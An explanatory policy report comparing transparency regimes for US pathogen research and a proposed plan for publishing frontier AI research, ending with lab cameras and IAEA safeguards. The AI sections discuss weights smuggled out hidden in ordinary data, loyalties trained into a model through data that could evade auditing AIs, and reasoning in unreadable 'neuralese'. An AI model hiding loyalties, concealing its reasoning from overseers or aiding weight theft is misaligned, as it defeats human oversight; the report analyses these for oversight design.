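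The draft also provides for a new data centre that would collect confidential reports of near misses and remove identifying details. NIH would not use the reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release. This makes sense because people describe their mistakes more freely when no penalty follows. However, the draft invites reports from institutions rather than individual workers, so a technician whose managers wanted an accident kept quiet would gain little from this system.

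NIH stopped taking comments on October 19, 2026. It was still considering the draft in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*.

### The 2025 executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), on May 5, 2025. It covers dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist a vaccine, with potentially significant consequences for society. The order called for a public source of information about the research programmes and awards involved, including those the government had stopped. Institutions with federal funding would have to report such work even when someone else paid for it, as far as the law allowed. The reporting was not to compromise national security or legitimate intellectual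 property.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. In the meantime, NIH acted to terminate and suspend funding, according to Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. The new policy came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project could produce one of the dangers the policy lists, a new independent body reviews it and advises the agency considering funding it. The body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security, business confidentiality or personal privacy.

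This is much less than the order called for. The policy does not provide for a public list of projects, and the review body could meet its duty by reporting, for example, that it had considered thirty proposals and advised against four. Institutions with federal funding must tell their main funding agency each year about dangerous or potentially dangerous work paid for with other money, but the agency will treat that information as proprietary where appropriate. Federal money can no longer pay for dangerous gain-of-function research, the order's main concern, so any that continues in the United States will need other funding, and the public will see less of it than of other high-risk research.

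Little of the new system was operating by mid-November 2026. Harvard Medical School reported that potentially dangerous projects remained paused until NIH set its own requirements.

Federal agencies had been withholding information about their risk reviews well before this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Department of Health and Human Services in *High Risk Research* (2026). The department told other federal officials how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and how it had dealt with the risks, but did not tell the public. GAO recommended that it share key information about the reviews more widely. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, though some of its officials told the auditors they supported publishing general information.

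### Labs without federal money

A company that takes no federal money can stay out of nearly all these records. The July 2026 policy "strongly encourages" such labs to adopt similar oversight and warns that labs that don't may find it harder to get federal funding later. That gives a company with rich investors little reason to comply. NIH's draft policy would cover privately funded work at any institution that receives some NIH money, but compliance would be voluntary everywhere else.

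The executive order had already told officials to produce, within 180 days, a strategy for limiting and tracking privately funded gain-of-function research, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority. In July 2026, the new policy acknowledged that stopping all such research would require action by Congress, and said an interagency working group would explore the options.

The problem long predates the order. GAO reported in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment labs. In 2023, GAO's *High-Risk Research* found that health officials had only limited oversight of privately funded research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reported a similar finding by federal biosecurity advisers, that privately funded research with pandemic risks happens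 largely out of view. U.S. Right to Know campaigns for greater openness, but its account agrees with GAO's. GAO has repeatedly called for a single body to assess the risks from high-containment labs nationwide, including private ones, but the government had not created one by December 2025.

Some cities have filled part of the gap. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has many biotechnology companies, requires private labs to follow NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA and get a city permit.

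### Select agents and the rule of secrecy

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, regulates everyone who possesses, uses or transfers select agents, whether their funding is public or private. Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. A private lab must therefore register with the government to keep a stock of Ebola virus, but it might not have to tell any federal agency if it alters an ordinary seasonal flu virus.

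The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the anthrax letters, limits what federal agencies can disclose in response to freedom of information requests. They cannot disclose registration records that identify a lab, its location or the agents it holds, nor can they disclose a lab's security measures or any notice it files about a theft, loss or release. Officials can also withhold identifying parts of an inspection report if they decide that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. The programme publishes yearly totals, but without identifying which labs had accidents. The July 2026 policy left these rules unchanged.

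Congress wanted to keep thieves from using public records to choose a target. With a complete register, someone who wanted a particular pathogen could look up every lab that stocked it and pick the one with the weakest security. A list of past thefts and losses might even show which lab to try first.

This reasoning is a strong argument for keeping security measures secret but a weaker one for keeping labs' identities secret. Scientists publish papers that name both the pathogen and their university, and NIH does not let institutions redact select agents from their minutes when the information is already widely available. A university website can therefore contain a fact that a federal official may not release. Secrecy probably does more to protect labs that publish little.

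Critics also object that local health officials may not know what is nearby. If a lab worker catches plague, hospital doctors who do not know that anyone in town handles it might treat the patient for ordinary pneumonia, delaying the right antibiotics and contact tracing by a day or two. The 2002 law restricts federal agencies, though, and does not stop a lab from telling its local health department. The programme's regulations require labs to plan with local emergency responders, but this does little for the health department if a lab speaks only to the fire service. Boston deals with this by requiring high-containment labs to get a permit from its public health commission.

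Telling a local health officer in confidence what a lab holds adds very little risk of theft and could save lives after an accident. The case for keeping local officials uninformed is therefore much weaker than the case for withholding a national list from the public.

| | University with NIH funding | Company with no federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with altered microbes | Committee review, with minutes online | Voluntary, unless local law requires review |
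| Accident reports to NIH | Available on request; online under the draft policy | None required |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal money; other funding reported to an agency, often in confidence | Oversight encouraged but not required |
| Select agents | Must register; site details withheld | Same |

### The Sunshine Project and Texas A&M

The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, Texas, tested the older system of releasing biosafety committee minutes on request. Its director, Edward Hammond, asked hundreds of institutions for their minutes and reported in *Mandate for Failure* (2004) that some committees had hardly met and others sent minutes with almost nothing in them. NIH now requires institutions to post their minutes, so readers no longer have to ask, but the posted minutes can still contain very little information.

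Hammond's best-known discovery came from Texas A&M University. In February 2006 a worker in one of its BSL-3 labs caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, during an experiment. The infection was uncovered through a request under Texas's public information law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The select agent rules required the university to tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did so only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project had asked about the infection, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007).

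CDC inspectors visited within weeks. In June, the Sunshine Project's statement *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)* revealed that three workers in another lab had tested positive for Q fever, also a bacterial disease. A hospital had telephoned the professor in charge and the university's biosafety officer with the results. On June 30 the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. In September it published a long list of safety violations and kept the suspension in place until the university corrected them, according to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). The university later paid a $1 million fine.

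A nonprofit used a records request to find an infection that the regulator had not learned about in more than a year. This is good evidence that outside readers can catch what officials miss, especially when a regulator relies on labs to report themselves. The 2002 secrecy law did not prevent the discovery because Hammond requested the records from the university under state law rather than from a federal agency. The state law would not have required a private university to release its files.

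This is still only one case. The group picked Texas A&M while looking into labs competing to host a new national biodefence facility, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, so it could easily have missed another university with the same problem. The discovery also depended on staff having written the infection down, and it came too late to protect the worker. Requiring universities to post accident reports might not have helped, since Texas A&M had already broken a reporting rule.

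Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told Congress that biodefence labs had expanded unsafely since 2002 and that inadequate transparency made the risks worse. His organisation, the Sunshine Project, has since closed. NIH's rule now puts minutes from very many committees online but provides no funding for anyone to read them. Language models make searching the minutes much cheaper than it was in 2007, but someone still has to recognise a suspicious entry and investigate it.

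### The burden on safe work

Many scientists accept that some research needs close oversight but fear that new rules will slow work that is already safe. Campus safety managers raised this with NIH before it wrote the draft policy. According to a summary by NIH (2026), participants warned that smaller institutions would struggle with broader rules because they have fewer resources. Some wanted reporting duties to depend on an incident's risk, and some suggested anonymous reports, which they thought would encourage people to come forward.

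NIH accepted part of this. Its draft would let one member or a small group approve many lower-risk experiments without the full committee, and would remove modified plants from the policy. Minor incidents would be reported to the institution rather than to NIH, but the institution would still have to post a report of nearly all of them. A bite from a laboratory mouse at the lowest biosafety level could require a public report even though it didn't have to be reported to NIH. Writing these reports is a poor use of a small safety office's time, and the trivial ones could make serious ones harder to find. A yearly count of minor incidents would be enough.

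NIH also met Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control of pathogen research (NIH, 2026). Its representatives wanted transparency and public involvement to be central to the policy, and wanted the rules to apply to everyone and become law. Universal rules would address one of the universities' fairer complaints, that a company doing the same experiment can currently avoid the paperwork. Publishing minutes, at least, adds little work. Committees already had to write them and supply them on request, so the new work is mostly checking for redactions and uploading a file.

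Scientists have objected more strongly to the July 2026 funding ban. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy defines several categories of research too broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of the society's officers said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar fears. Even some supporters of tighter regulation thought the wording was too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

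The scientific value of this research is disputed. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split evenly over whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Such benefits are reasons not to ban the research, and publishing a list of approved projects would not ban any of them. Openness could also help scientists defend their work by letting outsiders see how carefully a committee had weighed the risks.

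### Canada and the Global BioLabs survey

Canada has done more to close the gap for private labs. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act generally requires a licence for work with pathogens that cause human disease, whoever funds the work. Licensed labs must report exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which publishes yearly analyses without naming the labs. Canada does not appear to require anything like the American committee minutes, so Canadians can learn about accidents nationwide but much less about a particular experiment nearby.

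The United States could combine the two systems by licensing private labs as Canada does and continuing to post minutes, since neither measure requires it to reveal a lab's security arrangements.

Most governments publish some guidance. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) found that almost all the G20 members it examined had guidance similar to America's, but that the documentation varied widely, including for high-risk agents such as Ebola virus. Fewer governments have rules on research that others could misuse. Global BioLabs, a project by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, reported in 2021 that only three of the 23 countries with BSL-4 labs had national policies for overseeing such research: Australia, Canada and the United States.

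Global BioLabs also maps the labs. Its 2023 report counted 69 BSL-4 labs in 27 countries, including some still under construction or planned. Anyone can consult the map, so keeping a BSL-4 lab's location secret offers little protection. The map does not show security details such as which freezer holds the Ebola virus, who has the key or when the guards change shift.

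## Publishing AI research as it happens

Total research transparency would let anyone follow nearly all frontier AI research as it happens, including code, experiments and training runs. The proposal is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, arrives in 2040 in the scenario, while the group expects it around 2030 without such a deal.

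Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had made the underlying argument a year earlier in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He argued that if a company built it in secret, a few insiders would decide for everyone whether it was safe, and would gain great power over everyone else. The measures he and Dean Ball proposed in 2024 included announcing major new capabilities without revealing how a model had reached them. The 2026 plan would make the methods public too. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the first principle he would put to a president was buying time, and the second was research transparency.

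### Inside the data centres

Companies would do all their training and experiments in research data centres and serve customers from separate inference data centres. An inference data centre would run only approved models. Users could send it any request, but only verified model output could leave, which is meant to stop anyone copying the weights. Research data centres are more dangerous because a company could use one to produce a much more capable model. Several companies would have their research data centres side by side on one campus. Each company would still own and run its own, while American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to check that it recorded its work.

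The records would go into three databases. The opaque database holds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), and some of the training data and training settings. Nobody, including the company's own researchers, may look at these directly. The internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work, and only people inside the security boundary can read it directly. Anyone can read the public database, which records whatever enters or leaves the data centre and what researchers do on its machines.

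Suppose an academic suspects that a company has begun rewarding its model for flattering users. She could have an AI inside the data centre search the internal database and write a short report. To get the report out, she would bid in a continuous auction for space on the outgoing connection. A copy would go into the public database, which anyone could read for free. She could also rent chips in the data centre, run experiments on a half-trained model and watch its error rate fall during training. The public would have the same access as the company's researchers, provided they could pay for the computing.

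The academic pays and everyone else benefits, so people might wait for someone else to pay to answer a useful question. Bandwidth should be cheap, because a 20-kilobyte report would occupy the connection for only a fiftieth of a second.

The plan has different rules for people who only use AI. Data centres would not have to record ordinary work in fields such as law and medicine, provided it ran on models behind the frontier. They would have to log AI that builds robots or chips, or does research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs to the research data centres so that safety researchers could study them.

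### One megabyte per second

The plan limits the outgoing connection to about one megabyte per second to protect the weights. A megabyte is roughly the text of a long novel, so the connection has ample room for code and reports, but the weights are far larger. The AI Futures Project accepts that almost all algorithms would become public immediately.

At that rate the connection carries 86.4 gigabytes a day. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, so a thief using the whole connection would need about 11.6 days to copy it. Ten terabytes would take about 116 days. The thief could halve either time by storing each weight in half a byte, though this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

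Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that moving the weights out over the network would take decades. That is true only if the thief risks using just a small fraction of the connection. At 1 per cent of capacity, 10 terabytes would take about 32 years, but a thief who controlled the whole connection would not need decades. The cap therefore gives guards time to notice a theft, and may leave a slow thief with an outdated model, but it does not make copying impossible.

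The public copy of outgoing traffic makes a fast theft harder to hide. The thief would have to outbid every other user for days or months, and anyone could ask why the data centre was sending out terabytes of unexplained numbers. But a patient thief could encrypt the weights and hide them in ordinary-looking data, such as experimental results. The public copy would then help the thief, who could download the results from the public database like everyone else and leave investigators no suspicious recipient to trace. Investigators might later reconstruct the theft from the record, but they could not get the weights back.

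The cap also covers only one of the routes by which weights can leave. Companies have to send finished weights to inference data centres over a much faster link, and anyone who broke into that link or one of those data centres could steal the weights without the delay the cap imposes.

### Four options and their leaks

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives. Each is meant to let the United States and China check that the other is following the deal, while protecting model weights from foreign governments and preserving public access to advanced models.

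| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees new research | Almost everyone | People on site; the public may get redacted reports | Researchers and auditors on site | Nobody, since large-scale research stops |
| Whether researchers can come and go | Yes | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Whether companies can train new models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
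| Rough share of algorithms that leak | 67% | 47% | 14% | No estimate |

The group calls the percentages very rough guesses and admits that its members are not security experts. Its reasoning is that some kinds of progress are easier to pass on than others. A person can describe a new architecture, the basic design of a network, in a paper or remember it. An improvement that comes from a huge new dataset is much harder to pass on, and the plan keeps some of the data in the opaque database. That helps explain why about a third of algorithmic progress would stay inside the companies even when they publish nearly all their research.

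Filtered transparency would still leak nearly half, mainly through researchers who leave the site and talk. Algorithmic security lowers the estimated leakage to 14 per cent by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or communicate with anyone outside. Governments would then have to trust the auditors almost completely, because governments would receive too little information to check the auditors' work.

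On these guesses, publishing everything would leak only 20 percentage points more than a system of guards and redactions, but this comparison leaves out how quickly the algorithms would leak. A rival can use a published algorithm the same day, whereas a departing researcher might take months to pass it on. The group has asked security experts to make their own forecasts, including of the speed of leaks.

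The AI Futures Project prefers publication because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects, which are secret AI programmes that break the deal. A covert project could read every published algorithm but would still be short of chips. In an exchange about its scenario, the group estimated that a covert Chinese project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, and said this shortage would make its progress slow. In *Additional research for Plan A*, though, the group acknowledged that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that much uncertainty remained.

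The calculation would change if researchers found a method that needed far fewer chips. A few hundred thousand might then be enough for the covert project, and under total research transparency it would learn the method on the day it was discovered.

### Who would judge the evidence

The group's main argument for publication is that it would lead to better rules. Officials who want to know whether a training method is safe currently have to ask the company that invented it, because few others have seen the latest evidence. They could consult rival companies, which would readily point out a competitor's recklessness but would also dislike rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, a university lab could publish its own analysis, and a court could check whether a regulator had treated a company fairly.

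Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports publishing AI research as it happens. It was written by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI models, who had just run METR's review of risks at several companies. METR had to justify its questions in advance by linking them to a known danger, and could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. It did get answers to specific questions. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all stated that they did not use designs that let a model reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read. But inspectors who must tie their questions to known risks will rarely find a danger that nobody has thought of.

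Publishing evidence does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The AI Futures Project lists ways the plan could fail, including regulators who defer to companies and leaders who approve a weak safety case because they want to succeed. In those cases the monitoring works, but people explain away the results. More outside readers would make that harder, since officials would have to explain themselves in public, but published data cannot force a president to stop a project.

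Regulators might also have too much to read. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic imagined an American agency with 200 employees. Academics email the agency to say that an Indian company's new model seems oddly clever and that the company's paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The agency is also handling complaints that a European model is biased against minorities, a Brazilian one is too persuasive and a computing cluster in the ocean is harming fish. By the time it begins talks with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a company could publish a great deal and still obscure the important part. The plan is meant to address this by letting outsiders search the internal database themselves instead of relying on the company's paper.

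*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection. It supports broad public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban once that knowledge is public. In the scenario, countries prohibit a training practice if a majority, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critic argues that this merely gives the strongest countries better information with which to threaten each other, and that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign without knowing how they would settle disputes. A member of the group that wrote the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one, and that it would gladly adopt a better design. The reply defends transparency as a first step, but does not address the worry that governments would refuse to take it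 without rules for what follows.

Publication would also let far more people do safety research. Most researchers who could study the safety of advanced AI do not work for a leading developer, so they cannot see those companies' newest models or results. Under the plan, they could rent computing power in the research data centre and test a model before the company had finished training it. The number who did so would depend on funding, because the plan provides no grants and the companies could outspend any university.

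The group concedes that openness could also discourage some safety work. A company that wants to know how often its model gives deceptive answers can currently test it privately and fix the problem. If the public could see every result, the company might skip the test or choose one its model would pass. Filtered transparency would reduce this temptation because fewer people would see an embarrassing result. Rules requiring certain tests would also help under either arrangement.

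### The incentive to race

AI companies now gain an advantage from each algorithm they discover and keep secret. The AI Futures Project argues that they would have much less reason to hurry if they had to share every discovery immediately. Its main example is neuralese, in which a model reasons in a form people can't read. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check it for signs of bad intentions, but each company has a motive to develop neuralese in case a competitor does so first. Under total research transparency, a company could see that its competitors were not developing neuralese, and it would gain little from going first because everyone could copy the method. Under filtered transparency, a company could keep the advantage and would have reason to persuade officials that the method was safe.

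Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that compulsory disclosure would damage the incentive to make discoveries. The group's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, largely accepts that disclosure would have this effect on commercial research and calls it an advantage. Governments can't withdraw an algorithm once it is known, so the plan would have AI improve mainly through more computing power, which they can count and switch off.

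Other critics doubt that the effect would be so strong. A company that publishes a method can still profit from using it first, and it would keep its chips, customers and private data. Researchers also like to publish. Nevin Freeman, who interviewed Romeo Dean about the AI Futures Project scenario Dean co-wrote, argued that open publication would recreate academic life inside well-funded companies and could motivate researchers more than secrecy does. Dean found this compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation rather than transparency.

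The history of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives the critics some support. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Sharing the idea hardly slowed the field. But Google was free to stop sharing later, and it became more secretive as competition grew. The example is therefore better evidence of how fast a published idea can spread than of what companies would do if they could never keep an idea secret.

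One critic of the scenario wanted the opposite policy, with security clearances for AI researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and Chinese officials stationed in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Lukas Finnveden replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could each exploit it secretly. A group member added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another reader pointed out that governments can relax secrecy later but cannot take back what they have published, which is a good reason to start with filtered transparency and publish more as they gain experience.

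The incentive argument is therefore the weakest part of the case for publication. It may hold for neuralese, which would give a company little except an advantage over competitors. It is less convincing for a method that makes training cheaper, because the company that discovers it saves money even if its competitors do too.

### Hidden loyalties and hidden data

The AI Futures Project believes that total research transparency would nearly eliminate the danger of hidden loyalties, because American and Chinese monitors would track each step of training and publish the record. A loyalty could stay secret only if the two governments colluded. Under filtered transparency, busy auditors might miss a hidden loyalty, or might notice it but stay silent because they share the company's politics.

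The plan's design weakens that claim. A company can teach a model a loyalty through its training data, for example by including thousands of conversations in which an assistant subtly steers users towards one political party. Much of that data would be in the opaque database. When challenged on this, a member of the group admitted in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the reply had been somewhat misleading. The public would see nearly all the code but only some of the training data, and could audit most of the data only through AI systems. Those systems could search for the steering conversations, but someone would have to make sure that they did not have the same loyalty.

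Seeing all the data might not be enough either. One commenter pointed to OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes, and doubted that anyone could tell from the data whether a model would game its instructions on a new task. They would rather have the weights than the data and code, because researchers have more methods for examining a trained model. Another commenter observed that models learn a growing share of their behaviour through trial and error, and that the initial training data does not reveal this behaviour.

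Krier had raised a related objection, that it was misleading to present the plan as friendly to open source when it bans the release of new models' weights. The group answered that the main benefit of open source is that users can check what they are getting, and that training code is far easier to check than billions of uninterpretable numbers. It also argued that published weights are easier to abuse than published code, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than training a new model.

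The plan would let outsiders run experiments on the model inside the data centre, which would partly substitute for access to the weights. For example, they could tell the model that a request came from its company's chief executive and see whether it behaved differently. The paper trail would be most useful against careless or crude manipulation, such as an instruction in the code. A skilled insider who hid a loyalty in the data would risk being caught by the auditing AI or the outside experimenters, but might still get past both.

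### Getting anyone to agree

A METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence calls total research transparency "a very tall order" because the world's most powerful companies would have to give up enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The writer expects governments to settle for something more limited, with outside auditors. The AI Futures Project also expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea, although some people in the industry like parts of it. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised the plan's push for transparency.

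A president could not impose the plan alone. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that private companies own the labs and data centres, that courts would hear the companies' property and constitutional claims, and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China presents a different difficulty, because the plan would let the public see what regulators are doing and why. Krier asked whether its authors knew how the Chinese state works. They replied that China might sign a deal because it is behind in AI and fears falling further behind, but they did not explain why its government would let citizens scrutinise its regulators.

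Krier also warned that the devices for checking the deal, including taps on data centre networks, would give governments the tools of repression. The group responded that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would let foreign governments and the public see the same things. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes this response, arguing that officials now generally need a reason to demand someone's conversations from a company, whereas the deal would give them physical access to the hardware that handles everyone's requests. This is a serious objection to monitoring inference data centres, but it has less force against publishing research, because a company's training code contains no private conversations.

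Governments could require companies to publish only some of their research, such as safety tests and the rules they use to reward their models. This would bring some of the benefits of transparency without giving away the most valuable algorithms. A member of the group wrote in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that Plan A does not depend on total research transparency and would also work with filtered transparency. The huge drawbacks of total transparency are hard to justify for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near.

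### Models already trained in public

Some research groups already let the public watch them train a model. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained a language model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer between March and July 2022. During training, anyone could follow progress updates on Twitter and view graphs of the model's error rate. The engineers also kept a public log of crashes and repairs. Typically one or two chips failed each week, and a software fault or a full disk sometimes stopped work for several hours.

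Meta published a similar logbook in 2022 for OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, but only when it released the model. Readers learned how often the engineers had restarted training, but they couldn't comment while training was under way. The logbook was still informative, and a delay of a few months would suit a company that feared giving competitors live updates.

Marin, a project that Stanford researchers launched in 2025, goes further than BLOOM by making the planning stage public. A researcher proposes an experiment on a public web page, usually with a hypothesis, and anyone may criticise it. The researcher then posts the code for review, runs the experiment and links to live graphs of the results. Failures stay on the record. Visitors could see the error rate of a 32-billion-parameter model jump repeatedly during training and follow the team's decision to change the model's architecture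 partway through.

These projects show that publishing a live research log is technically easy. Engineers already produce the graphs and notes for their own use, so sharing them takes little extra work. The projects also come close to the public access the AI Futures Project wants, except that they don't give the public the right to run experiments on the developer's machines.

BigScience and Marin have less to protect than a frontier company. They give away their finished weights, so they don't need guards, opaque databases or a slow connection. BLOOM's weights take up about 330 gigabytes and could be sent over the plan's outgoing connection in under four days. The models are also much smaller than those at the frontier. Training BLOOM took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations, about 1/250 of the threshold in California's SB 53, and a reader who copied the method would have gained no dangerous ability.

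A visitor to a public log also cannot confirm that it is complete. Marin's researchers choose to record their work on the site, and someone who wanted to run a secret experiment could use another machine. A company under commercial pressure would have far more reason to hide experiments than an academic project. The AI Futures Project's monitors are meant to address this problem by accounting for every chip in the building, and no open training project has tried anything like it.

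## Cameras inside laboratories

A camera can record things that people would rather leave out of a research log. Health agencies and weapons inspectors have filmed sensitive work for decades, nearly always for a small number of trained viewers. A useful system needs a good view of the work, footage that nobody can fake, a way to transmit and store it, someone to review it, and a plan for responding when something looks wrong.

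### The CDC's button-operated cameras

In June 2014 the CDC sent out anthrax samples that staff had not properly killed. Three months earlier, one of its labs had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain before shipping it. Boiling anthrax for ten minutes is one approved way to kill it, but a supervisor outside the room could not see whether a worker had stopped early.

Jim Pirkle, who ran a CDC laboratory division, suggested filming that step. Scientific American's *New Tracking Technologies Aim to Prevent Sloppy Handling at U.S. Biolabs* reports that the agency decided against ordinary ceiling cameras because they would have been too far from the samples and produced files too large to share quickly. A computer scientist in Pirkle's lab instead put a tiny time-lapse camera in a waterproof case and fixed it to the heating block. The worker presses one button to start recording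 and another to send the footage to a supervisor. The supervisor must review the footage before the sample can leave the lab, and can fast-forward through an hour's work in a few minutes.

This last rule is the best part of the design because the supervisor doesn't have to watch live. A dangerous sample stays where it is until someone has checked the recording. The video also shows only hands and equipment, and the manager of one team of 11 said they were fine with it.

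Steenhuysen (2015) reported in *CDC installing cameras in labs in agency-wide safety push* that by January 2015 the CDC had 67 cameras and had spent about $84,000, or roughly $1,250 per camera. The video left the containment area over Wi-Fi, and supervisors could watch it live or later.

Pirkle believed the cameras would have prevented both accidents. That is plausible for the anthrax accident, since the film would have shown a missing step. It is less certain for the flu accident, because contamination is invisible and the camera would have helped only if the worker had visibly skipped a precaution. In December 2014, months after the trial began, a CDC worker without a face mask handled live Ebola virus that should have been dead, though nobody was harmed. The agency then considered using vials of different colours for live and killed samples, which would help prevent mix-ups that a camera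 on a heating block could miss.

The CDC's fact sheet *Laboratory Safety* calls the cameras a "secondary verification" of critical steps. The agency does not appear to have published how many mistakes the cameras caught, so the trial is better evidence that targeted video is inexpensive and tolerable than that it works. The trial also tested whether cameras catch honest mistakes, not theft, since a thief would not press the button.

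### Video in American high-containment labs

Cameras that start automatically are more useful against theft. The directors of all the major BSL-4 labs in the United States met in 2008, and LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues (2009), in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory*, reported that every such lab had remote-controlled cameras that could follow a person around. The cameras could record continuously, or start when a motion detector or an access device on a room or freezer triggered them. Most freezers holding dangerous pathogens also recorded who took material out, so an investigator could match a name in the freezer log with footage of what that person did next.

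The directors were responding to a proposal that two people be present whenever anyone worked in a BSL-4 lab. They preferred video, except for risky jobs such as handling monkeys, arguing that a colleague there only to watch would make the worker hurry and would face unnecessary danger. The directors had an interest in opposing the proposal, since they would have had to find the extra staff, but their point about danger is sound.

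BSL-3 labs were far more numerous and were filmed less. In 2008 the microbiologist Richard Ebright said in Katsnelson's *How to fix biosecurity?* that about 15,000 people worked in some 400 BSL-3 labs, few of which had video in their workspaces. He thought that cameras and a two-person rule would very likely have prevented the anthrax letters of 2001. Debra Sharpe, who oversaw security at Southern Research, was more doubtful. Southern Research used both measures after accidentally shipping live anthrax in 2004, but she said that someone who wanted to take a select agent out of a BSL-3 lab could still do it. Her view deserves some weight because she also recommended cameras as a cheap improvement.

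The National Select Agent Registry's *Security FAQ's* (2010) told American labs that the regulations did not require surveillance cameras. Labs had to keep footage for three years if the footage counted as a record under the regulations, but other footage had no set retention period. The government has since tightened security for the most dangerous agents, but does not appear to have required labs to film bench work.

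### Cameras that the owner cannot tamper with

All these systems belong to the lab, which is a problem if the lab's leaders are under suspicion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, cannot rely on a government's video, so it installs its own cameras in sealed housings that reveal any attempt to open them.

The IAEA says that long-lasting batteries keep the cameras running without outside power, and that three layers of cryptography protect the footage. Encryption keeps others from viewing the images, and authentication lets an inspector check that a file came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered it. Some cameras send images to the agency in real time, while others store them until an inspector visits and compares them with the operator's declarations.

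The IAEA had more than 1,400 cameras when it published that description. It later counted 1,563 cameras, 137 remotely monitored facilities, 24,800 seals, and 3,011 verification visits and other field checks. In the year to June 2025, it extended the system by approving routine remote transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA keeps most of what it learns about individual sites confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often cameras have exposed wrongdoing.

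Nuclear fuel is well suited to this kind of monitoring. Fuel assemblies are heavy and countable, and refuelling a reactor can take weeks, so a camera over a storage pool mainly has to show whether anything left. A microbiologist's freezer is harder to monitor because organisms multiply, and a full set of vials doesn't prove that nobody took a sample.

In any building, authentication can prove that a camera recorded a scene at a certain time, but not that the camera was pointing at the right place, so someone can still do forbidden work in the next room.

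### Iraq's watched factories

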